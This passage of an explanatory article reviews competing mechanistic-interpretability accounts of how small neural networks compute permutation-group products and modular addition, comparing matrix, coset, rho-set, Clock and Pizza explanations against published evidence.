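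Wu and colleagues also explain the output weights and the bias. The bias adds the sign of z to every logit, which favours even answers. Both neurons have an output weight of minus the sign of z. When the product is odd, one of them fires, raising the logits of odd answers and lowering those of even answers enough to overcome the bias. When the product is even, neither fires, so the bias still favours even answers.

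The sign cuts 120 possible answers to 60. The disagreement is about how the network does the rest.

### The matrix account

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The signs are a representation by 1 × 1 matrices. S₃ also has a representation by 2 × 2 matrices. If we label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. No line through the triangle's centre stays in place under all six of these, so the representation can't be split into smaller ones, which makes it an irreducible representation, or irrep.

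S₅ has seven irreps. The most important here is the "standard" one, which works like the triangle but with five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, so its matrices are 4 × 4.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. In the triangle example it is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, 0 for each reflection and −1 for each of the other two rotations. In general, the trace is largest for a matrix that changes nothing. If ρ(x) is the matrix for x, then

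trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹

is largest when z = xy, because z⁻¹ then exactly undoes xy. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses this fact. Its embeddings look up ρ(x) and ρ(y), its ReLU layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and its output weights compute the trace for every z. They arrived at this by generalising an algorithm that Nanda and others had already proposed for networks trained on modular addition.

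They gave four lines of evidence, mainly from one network trained on S₅. One was that the traces for the sign and standard irreps explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and the other irreps contributed nothing. When they replaced the logits with an approximation based on these traces, the loss fell by 70%.

They also examined the weights. Each embedding could vary in 120 independent directions, but almost all of its variance lay in the 17 that correspond to these two irreps (16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for a sign). In the output weights, 5.96% of the variance remained unexplained.

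The hidden neurons fell into separate groups, with seven for the sign, 119 for the standard irrep and two that never fired. In the activations of the 119 neurons, Chughtai and colleagues found a component that varied like the entries of ρ(xy), and they could recover the matrices from it almost exactly. But it made up only 11.3% of the variance. The entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) accounted for 76.7%, and 12.1% was unexplained.

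Finally, they ran ablations. Removing the ρ(xy) component for the standard irrep raised the loss from 0.00000238 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers the same probability. Removing the components for ρ(x) and ρ(y) did not change the loss.

This is a lot of evidence, and the ablations show that the network depends on something that varies with ρ(xy). But recovering the matrices is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chughtai and colleagues looked for them within the directions that correspond to ρ(xy). Finding them there shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the network computes the product as a separate step.

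### The coset account

A subgroup is a group inside a larger group. In S₃, two permutations leave the object in place 3 alone: the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps places 1 and 2. They form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of places 1 and 3 gives two permutations that send the object in place 3 to place 1. This pair is a left coset of the subgroup, and the left cosets sort all six permutations by where they send the object in place 3. Right cosets, which come from doing the extra swap before rather than after, sort the permutations by which object they bring to place 3.

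Stander and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this for a list of numbers f and a subgroup H, they used

C(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) ÷ (variance of f)

A score of zero means that f is constant on every coset. For one neuron, the score fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to less than 0.00001 after 130,000. S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so the team could test all of them on every neuron. Over 99.2% of the neurons in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆ scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 0.000001.

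Their main example is a neuron that helps determine whether the product sends the object in place 5 to place 1. L(x) depends only on which place's object x sends to place 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for places 1 to 5. R(y) depends only on which place y sends the object in place 5 to, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The product sends the object in place 5 to place 1 exactly when these two places are the same, which is exactly when L(x) and R(y) add up to zero.

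For example, suppose y sends the object in place 5 to place 2, so R(y) = −2. If x moves the object in place 2 to place 1, then L(x) = 2 and the sum is zero. If x leaves the object in place 1 where it is, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. But if x moves the object in place 4 to place 1, the sum is −4 and ReLU gives zero. Of the 25 combinations, ten make the neuron fire, ten give a negative sum and five give a sum of zero. So if the neuron fires, the product doesn't send 5 to 1, but if it outputs zero, the product may or may not. Stander and colleagues argued that extra neurons with different values for the same pair of places have to make up for this.

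There are 25 questions of the form "does the product send the object in place j to place i?", and together their answers determine a permutation of five objects. On this account, the network works by ruling out possible permutations. These questions are based on one type of subgroup, but networks can also use others, and many used a mixture.

To test whether these neurons are enough for the task, they deleted every neuron that scored 1 or more. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅, accuracy did not change, and in the other two it fell to 99% and 98%. When they deleted every neuron that scored at least 0.00001, which was 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, the median accuracy was still 100%. This is good evidence for a localisation claim, that the coset neurons are enough, but weak evidence about the algorithm, since the matrix account could be true of the same neurons.

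### The same evidence, read twice

Stander and colleagues reviewed the four lines of evidence for the matrix account and argued that the logits fit cosets equally well. In the standard irrep, for example, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place, minus one. The permutations that send a given object to a given place form a coset, so each of those objects corresponds to one such coset containing both xy and z. A network that counts these shared cosets would therefore produce the same logits as one that computes the trace, up to a constant.

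The ablations favoured neither account. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all of them, but they also found that the weights concentrated on particular irreps were essential to the network's performance.

They could not confirm the other two lines of evidence. Apart from the sign, they found no similar lookup table of matrices in the embeddings or output weights, and they found no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. They did find that the weights were concentrated on the same irreps, but attributed this to the cosets. So the two teams mostly agreed on what the weights looked like but disagreed on whether they amounted to a table of matrices.

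Stander and colleagues also reported findings that the matrix account does not predict. The most important is that the neurons are constant on cosets. Another is that neurons with the same coset had very similar output weights, with a mean correlation of 0.81, while neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate (the same apart from a relabelling of the objects) had a correlation of about zero. They also found networks that used the same subgroup with different irreps, although the neurons behaved the same way. They concluded that the irreps were irrelevant to the circuit's computation, but said they couldn't explain why each circuit always used a single irrep.

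The first team knew about this work. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions throughout the project and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### Interventions that both accounts could pass

To avoid relying on observation, Stander and colleagues designed interventions to break the coset mechanism in specific ways. Wu and colleagues later repeated these interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. The numbers 0 to 52 form a group under this addition. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so the coset account can't be true of these networks.

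| Intervention | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of L and R | 100% | 0.00000197 | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of L only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of R only | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
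| Add noise, mean 0, spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.00000296 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Add noise, mean 0, spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Add noise, mean 1, spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise, mean −1, spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The results for S₅ match the predictions of the coset account. L and R still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does. Noise that raises the sums does more damage than noise that lowers them, because it makes neurons fire when they should be silent. The absolute value should help, since it lets a neuron respond to a sum of −4 as well as 4.

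But every intervention has an effect in the same direction on the modulo-53 networks, which have no cosets to detect. (Their loss before any intervention is higher because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps.) The interventions therefore don't distinguish networks that detect cosets from networks that don't. The results still give the coset account some support, because they could have contradicted it.

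The fall in loss when the absolute value replaces ReLU seemed to be the most striking result, and Stander and colleagues listed it among the facts that the matrix account couldn't explain. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and in the circuits they describe, the t/2 parts cancel when summed over all the neurons, leaving only the |t|/2 parts. Replacing ReLU with |t| therefore roughly doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Doubling the logits roughly squares the small probabilities of wrong answers, and so roughly squares the loss. The original loss of 0.0711 squared is 0.0051, close to the 0.0045 observed. For S₅, squaring the loss gives about 4 × 10⁻¹², and the expected figure is somewhat lower if several wrong answers share the probability.

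### What both accounts left out

Wu and colleagues object that the matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. "The hidden layer multiplies the matrices" is the kind of filler that makes a mechanism sketch look complete. A layer that adds two numbers and applies ReLU has no obvious way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, and the main thing to explain is how it might do so.

They object that the coset account doesn't determine the weights. Suppose we change the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example neuron to 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4, and change R(y) to match. L and R still cancel exactly when the product sends 5 to 1, but for many other products the sum is now so close to zero that the neuron hardly responds. The account doesn't explain why the network avoids such values. It constrains the output weights only to be lower for answers in the coset than for answers outside it, so they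 are almost as free as these values. It also omits the bias, which Wu and colleagues found to be large in practice.

### Vectors that change places

Wu and colleagues started from the observation that each neuron's weights are a combination of the entries of one irrep's matrices, and asked which combination. For the standard irrep there are 16 coefficients, which can be arranged in a 4 × 4 matrix. Each neuron's coefficient matrix could be built from just two vectors. The first, a, was nearly the same for every neuron with the same irrep. The second vectors fell into tight clusters, and applying any ρ(x) to the centre of one cluster gave the centre of another.

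They call a set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep permute a ρ-set (ρ is the Greek letter rho). The corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for S₃, and the five evenly spaced points are one for S₅. Each neuron uses two vectors b and b′ from the set, which may be the same vector, and up to scale its weights are

L(x) = b·ρ(x)a

R(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′

U(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′

For every choice of b and b′, a complete circuit has a neuron or a group of neurons that adds up to one neuron, so the standard irrep needs 5² = 25 such neurons or groups.

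For the standard irrep, this is a coset neuron, although it looks very different from one. Let the vectors be b₁ to b₅, and let v₁ to v₅ be the numbers a·b₁ to a·b₅. Since ρ(y) moves the vectors just as y moves the objects, R(y) is −vₖ, where k is the place to which y sends object j, and L(x) is vₘ, where m is the place from which x fills place i. If v₁ to v₅ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, this is the example that Stander and colleagues gave.

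What the formula adds is how the neurons fit together, and S₃ is small enough to check by hand. Take the triangle's corners as the ρ-set and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1, 0 and −1. There are nine neurons. The neuron for places i and j has an output weight of −1 for answers that send j to i and +½ for all others. Let x and y both be the permutation that changes nothing, so that this is also the correct answer. Adding up the neurons gives

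logit of z = 2 − 1.5 × [total of ReLU(v at the place where z sends j, minus v at j), over the three objects j]

For the correct answer, all three differences are zero. For a wrong answer, at least one is nonzero, but they still add up to zero because z only rearranges the same three numbers. At least one difference is therefore positive, and it passes through the ReLU and lowers the logit. The same reasoning works for five objects and for any x and y.

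This also answers the worry about lost information. One neuron may not detect a wrong answer because the sum is negative, but if all the neurons share the same v, at least one will detect it. The circuit doesn't need extra neurons for the same pair of places.

The table compares this circuit with the two simpler rules.

| Answer z | Trace | Objects sent to the right place, minus one | ρ-set circuit |
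|---|---|---|---|
| changes nothing (correct) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| swaps 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| swaps 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| swaps 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three give the correct answer. The trace and the coset count produce identical logits, so no one could tell them apart by their logits alone. The ρ-set circuit penalises one swap more than the other two, because v₁ and v₃ are further apart.

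Rearranging Wu and colleagues' formula shows how close it is to the matrix account. The logit it gives is

trace of ρ(x)Zρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹

where Z is a fixed matrix that depends on a and the ρ-set. If Z were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this would be the formula that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. For the standard irrep it can't be, even up to scale, because all the numbers v would have to be equally far apart, and no three numbers are. But the formula has a large component that behaves like the trace, which may be why the matrix account predicted the logits so well.

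The ρ-set account also helps explain a pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. S₅ has two four-dimensional irreps, and networks learned the standard one much more often than the other, sign-standard. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for sign-standard, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Wu and colleagues report that ordering all the irreps by ρ-set size matches how often networks learned them, while ordering them by dimension does not. The six-dimensional irrep, which no network learned in 50 runs, would need 400 neurons, but the network has only 128. The frequencies were already known, so this isn't a new prediction.

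### Why it takes both patterns

Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's weights come from a single irrep, and Stander and colleagues observed that the weights are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues later proved that a list of numbers with both properties must have the form a·ρ(y)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set, and that neither property alone guarantees this form.

A list that depends only on where y sends object 5 is constant on cosets whatever its five values are, so the values could be 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3. These values average 1, and that constant part belongs to the trivial irrep, which assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The list therefore mixes two irreps. Requiring a single irrep removes the constant and leaves 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Other subgroups can mix in more irreps, so the requirement removes more. Cosets alone therefore can't explain the concentration on one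 irrep.

Conversely, the trace of ρ(y) comes from a single irrep but is not constant on any cosets. For the standard irrep, it reaches its maximum only when y is the identity, so it distinguishes the identity from every other permutation.

A short proof shows that the two properties together are enough. A list that is constant on cosets depends only on which coset y is in. We can represent the cosets by perpendicular vectors that y permutes, and write the list as a fixed vector times one of those vectors after y permutes it. This representation splits into irreps, so the list splits into a sum with one term for each irrep. If only one irrep is present, only its term is nonzero. In that term, the irrep's matrix acts on the projection of one of the perpendicular vectors. The irrep's matrices still permute these projections, which form the ρ-set.

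The two teams' observations already included Wu and colleagues' description of a single embedding of a single neuron. They did not include the facts that make the network produce the right answer: the link between a neuron's embeddings and its output weights, and that neurons share the same *a* and cover every pair of vectors.

### Which claims survive

The verdicts below depend on the ρ-set account being correct, and it seems to be correct for about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅.

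| Claim | Made by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's weights come from one irrep | Chughtai and colleagues | True observation |
| The embeddings store the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) | Chughtai and colleagues | Partial error |
| The logits are sums of traces | Chughtai and colleagues | Partial error |
| The ReLU layer multiplies the matrices | Chughtai and colleagues | Fundamental error about the neurons |
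| Each neuron is constant on cosets | Stander and colleagues | True observation |
| Neurons rule out answers by coset | Stander and colleagues | Partial error |
| The irreps are irrelevant to the mechanism | Stander and colleagues | False |
| Neurons compare projections of a ρ-set | Wu and colleagues | True, but limited in scope |

The claim about the embeddings is partly wrong. With a single shared a, the left embeddings of a standard circuit contain only the four numbers in the vector ρ(x)a, not all 16 entries of the matrix ρ(x). The output weights do span all 16 entries of ρ(z).

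The claim about multiplication is the hardest to judge. For the layer as a whole, the error is an extra matrix Z in the middle of a product, and one could reasonably call that partial. But the claim was about how ReLU neurons turn two inputs into an answer, and at that level the correction replaces the multiplication step. Each neuron compares two numbers and lowers the logits of some answers if one number is larger. No neuron or group of neurons has to compute ρ(x)ρ(y) first.

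The coset account does better on this point. The corrected circuit for the standard irrep keeps its central step, in which a neuron fires only if the product is outside a coset and then counts against the answers inside it. Wu and colleagues add the shared values, the exact output weights and the bias. Stander and colleagues were largely right in their criticism of the earlier team about the multiplication, but they were wrong to dismiss the irrep pattern that team had found and to say that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network.

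Wu and colleagues are more modest about their own account, which did not fit 45 of their 100 networks trained on S₅. In those networks, either *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The account also did not fit 48% of the networks trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects. They discovered this when they tried to use their account to prove lower bounds on accuracy and could not get useful bounds for many networks. The networks in which *a* varied tended to have higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them with a poorer solution. All the S₅ networks they examined still showed both of the earlier patterns. For those that don't fit the account, researchers can describe what each neuron responds to but not how the neurons together arrive at the answer.

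## Was the accepted explanation of modular addition right?

The matrix account of permutation networks grew out of an earlier account of modular addition, the task of adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Nanda, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm small transformers learn for this task. Many researchers still accept this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the algorithm in the same words, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) presents it as one of the first clear examples of a general circuit.

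But in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined published networks and concluded that the circuit does not occur naturally in practice. Their results cast doubt on the step that combines the two inputs. Most of what Nanda and colleagues measured still holds, partly because they had never fully explained that step.

### Adding angles on a clock

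On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1. The hand starts at 300°, turns another 90° and ends at 390°, which is the same as 30°. Adding angles this way works for any modulus p if each number t is placed on a circle at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/p (2π is a full turn in radians). The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times you go round the circle while counting from 0 to p.

A network stores such a point as two coordinates, cos(wt) and sin(wt), so it can't simply add the angles. It would have to use the identities

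cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It could then score every possible answer c with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is largest when c is the right answer. This last step is easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the inputs and can be fixed weights. The step before it is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both change with the input.

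Nanda and colleagues proposed this algorithm, which later became known as the Clock. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on 30% of all pairs with a modulus of 113. It used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency is not enough in practice because it produces near-ties. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores separates it from the right answer.

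### What the evidence covered

The embeddings, which turn each number into a list of activations, had significant components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from neurons to logits were almost entirely sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons' activations according to these weights, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the results.

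The Clock's formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values reduced the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, which suggests that the remaining 5% was mostly noise left over from training. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing. Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used three or four frequencies each and gave similar results.

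This is strong evidence about what goes into the network's nonlinear layer and what comes out, but it doesn't explain what happens in between. When Nanda and colleagues replaced most neurons' activations with approximations built from products of two sines or cosines, the loss rose by only 3%. So the activations do contain the products that the Clock requires. As with the permutation networks, though, it isn't obvious how ReLU neurons would multiply sines and cosines.

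Attention heads can multiply because a head scales what it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. But in the main network, only two of the four heads did this, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two nearly cancelled each other's variation and mainly amplified the embeddings. Most of the multiplication at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore have happened in the ReLU layer, whose workings remained unexplained.

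### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers with a modulus of 59. In some, they fixed every attention head to give the two numbers equal weight, so attention could not multiply. These networks still learned the task perfectly.

Zhong and colleagues proposed that such a network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, which is why they called this algorithm the Pizza. Its coordinates are

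cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The second factor depends only on the sum of the numbers, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The first factor determines the midpoint's distance from the centre and which side it is on.

The network now has half the angle it needs, and sometimes it has the opposite direction. Doubling the angle solves both problems, since two opposite directions become the same when doubled. One way to do this is to use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. (At t = 22.5° they are 0.54 and 0.71, so it is only roughly true.) ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The resulting logit for answer c is

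|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. If the two points are nearly opposite, their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is close to zero.

Suppose the modulus is 59, a = 0 and b = 29. At frequency 1, the points are 177° apart and the factor is about 0.03. At frequency 2, they are 6° apart and the factor is about 1.00. The table shows the logits for the right answer and for two of the closest wrong answers.

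| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (correct) | 0.0266 | 0.9986 | 1.0252 |
| 30 | 0.0265 | 0.9760 | 1.0025 |
| 0 | −0.0266 | 0.9929 | 0.9663 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.00015, which a little noise could reverse. The lead is 0.006 with frequency 2 alone, because 0 and 29 are next to each other when the numbers go round the circle twice, and 0.023 with both frequencies. Frequency 2 is also weak when the numbers differ by about 15, but there the factor for frequency 1 is 0.70.

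Zhong and colleagues found the blind spots in a trained network. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for particular differences between a and b. With three circles, accuracy rose to 91.4%. In a standard transformer with three circles, accuracy was 100% regardless of the difference.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for deciding which algorithm a network uses. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. If the network only averages the two embeddings, the same change to either one must have the same effect. In the Clock, the effects usually differ because changing one input has an effect that depends on the value of the other. On a scale where 100% means the two gradients point in the same direction, the paper's typical Pizza network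 scored 99.37% and its typical Clock network 33.36%.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. "The Clock and the Pizza" calculates it by taking the standard deviation of the correct logits for each difference, averaging these, and dividing by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is near zero if the difference determines the logit and near one if it is irrelevant. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The paper gives 0.4 as the usual boundary but uses 0.6 when mapping which settings lead to which algorithm.

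That experiment mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But by a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed their embeddings on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza account covers.

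Variance explained, the measure behind much of the original evidence, is poor at distinguishing the Clock formula from the Pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each formula explains 81% of the variance of artificial logits generated from the other. The figure follows from the Pizza formula's extra |cos| factor, which averages 2/π over a circle while its square averages ½, and (2/π)² ÷ ½ is 0.81. A more useful measure is how much variance the Pizza formula explains beyond what the Clock formula already does. It adds 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits but at most 0.12 percentage points in the trained networks in that study.

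### How ReLU doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues had run the ReLU layer on every input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but that check doesn't explain how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how it does in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They studied networks with constant attention, so their explanation applies directly to the Pizza and only by analogy to Nanda and colleagues' network.

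Nearly every neuron in these networks responds mainly to one frequency. Write s for the direction of the midpoint, w(a + b)/2. Apart from a factor for the distance from the centre, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where φ is the neuron's own phase, the angle by which its wave is shifted. Its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the phase. The phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up all the neurons approximates an integral:

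∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the schoolbook method of estimating an area.

The identity works because ReLU cuts off the bottom half of the wave, leaving a mixture of waves that includes one at double the frequency. The output weights also vary at double the frequency, so they pick out that wave, and the rest cancel around the circle.

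Even five neurons approximate the integral fairly well. If their phases are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and s and wc are both zero, their activations are 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31. The output weights of the three active neurons are 1, −0.81 and −0.81. Multiplying each activation by its output weight and adding the results gives 0.5. Multiplying that by the width of each rectangle, 2π/5, gives 0.63, and the exact answer is 0.67. In the trained network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the error was between 3% and 5%.

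They trained 151 networks and checked the integral only in the 100 where each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. The errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. Numerical integration therefore seems to be common in these networks, but it doesn't fully explain all of them.

### Clock logits without a Clock

In Yip and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance of the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. This result did not fit with the network's constant attention, which can't carry out the Clock's multiplication.

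The explanation lies in a small second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a = 0 and b = 29, the first factor at frequency 1 is +1.00, so the second wave raises the logit most where the Pizza's logit is smallest. When a = b, the factor is −1 and the second wave lowers a logit that was already large. If the second wave has 0.4 times the weight of the first, the combined factor stays between 0.4 and about 0.71, whereas the Pizza's own factor ranges from 0 to 1. The logits then look much more like the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had also seen the extra circles, which they called accompanying pizzas, but thought the circles did not significantly affect the final predictions.

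*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network can produce the Clock's formula without multiplying the inputs before the ReLU. Each ReLU neuron receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are independent random phases, and its output weights have the phase φ₁ + φ₂. The average contribution to a logit is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), as in the Clock, and the probability of the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) contains similar proofs for networks built from square waves and cosines.

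The logit fit in the original study is therefore good evidence for how that network reads out its answer, but weak evidence for how it combines a and b.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

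They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor except 1, the remainders on division by each factor identify any number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network could work out each remainder separately and choose the answer that fits them all. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, like the cosets in the permutation networks.

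A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. In the worked example, the nearest neighbours of 29 are 28 and 30 at frequency 1, and 0 and 58 at frequency 2. Neither circle clearly separates 29 from its neighbours, but 29 is the only number that the sets {28, 29, 30} and {0, 29, 58} share.

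They also proved how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random out of those available for modulus n, and its logits follow the Clock's formula. Then with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of n = 59, and nine for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

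This prediction succeeded, but it barely tests the disputed step, because the proof uses only the form of the logits. Networks trained with a modulus of 66 gave a more specific result. They favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were doing something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its input, before ReLU, is a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency, with no terms that multiply the two. This description fitted the first layer well in standard transformers, transformers with constant attention and networks without attention. Most networks kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced the first-layer neurons with simple versions.

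At this point they still described the Clock and the Pizza as very different circuits. They compared the shared algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of links, which programmers can implement with either a linked list or a queue. They also hoped to extend the shared algorithm to permutation groups, but they relied on the coset account that Wu and colleagues had already revised.

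### The published networks, examined again

By December, the same two lead authors had argued that the circuits were the same too. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the shape traced by their preactivations (the values they receive before applying ReLU) over all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the preactivations would depend only on a + b and would lie on a circle. If the network had averaged the two points, the preactivations would fill a disc. If it had kept the points separate, their four coordinates would trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

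They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Pizza and Clock networks and plotted one frequency from each. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. A simple network that adds the embeddings and passes the sum to a ReLU layer gave the same result. A network that instead receives the two embeddings side by side gave a torus.

They then trained many more networks of all four kinds with a modulus of 59. The paper gives 703 as the total in one place and as the number of each kind in another. For each neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. If a neuron shifts its two waves by the same angle, that pair has a = b. In the three kinds of network with a disc, most neurons peaked on or close to this diagonal. They also ran a test that counts the holes in a shape. Across 100 random seeds, it mostly found discs in the first layer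 of these networks and tori in the fourth kind.

They compared the kinds of network using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero if the distributions are identical. The table lists this distance for where the neurons peak and for Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

| Comparison | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
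| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and added embeddings | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and side-by-side embeddings | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of transformer are closest to each other on all three measures, but they are not identical. (The main text gives 0.024 for the first figure, not 0.034, which makes little difference.) Every comparison was statistically significant, but with so many neurons even a tiny difference would be, so the size of the difference is what matters. The difference in gradient symmetricity is large. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that this measure separates the two fairly well, though not in every case. In an appendix they conclude from these distances that neither transformer is performing vector addition, which is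 hard to reconcile with their main claim that both produce the vector-addition disc.

### What the disc rules out

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proved which shapes the preactivations can form, assuming that every neuron is simple and that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution. The preactivations form a disc if each neuron's two phases are equal and a torus otherwise, so they can't form the Clock's circle.

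The theorem is less informative than it sounds because its first assumption, that neurons are simple, already excludes the Clock. A simple neuron contains no products by definition, and the Clock's circle needs them. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether real neurons are simple. According to both this study and the earlier one, most nearly are. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some first-layer neurons in standard transformers contain a second term that depends on a + b. They describe attention as a "weak non-linearity". This is what one would expect if a few heads multiply, as Nanda and colleagues had reported.

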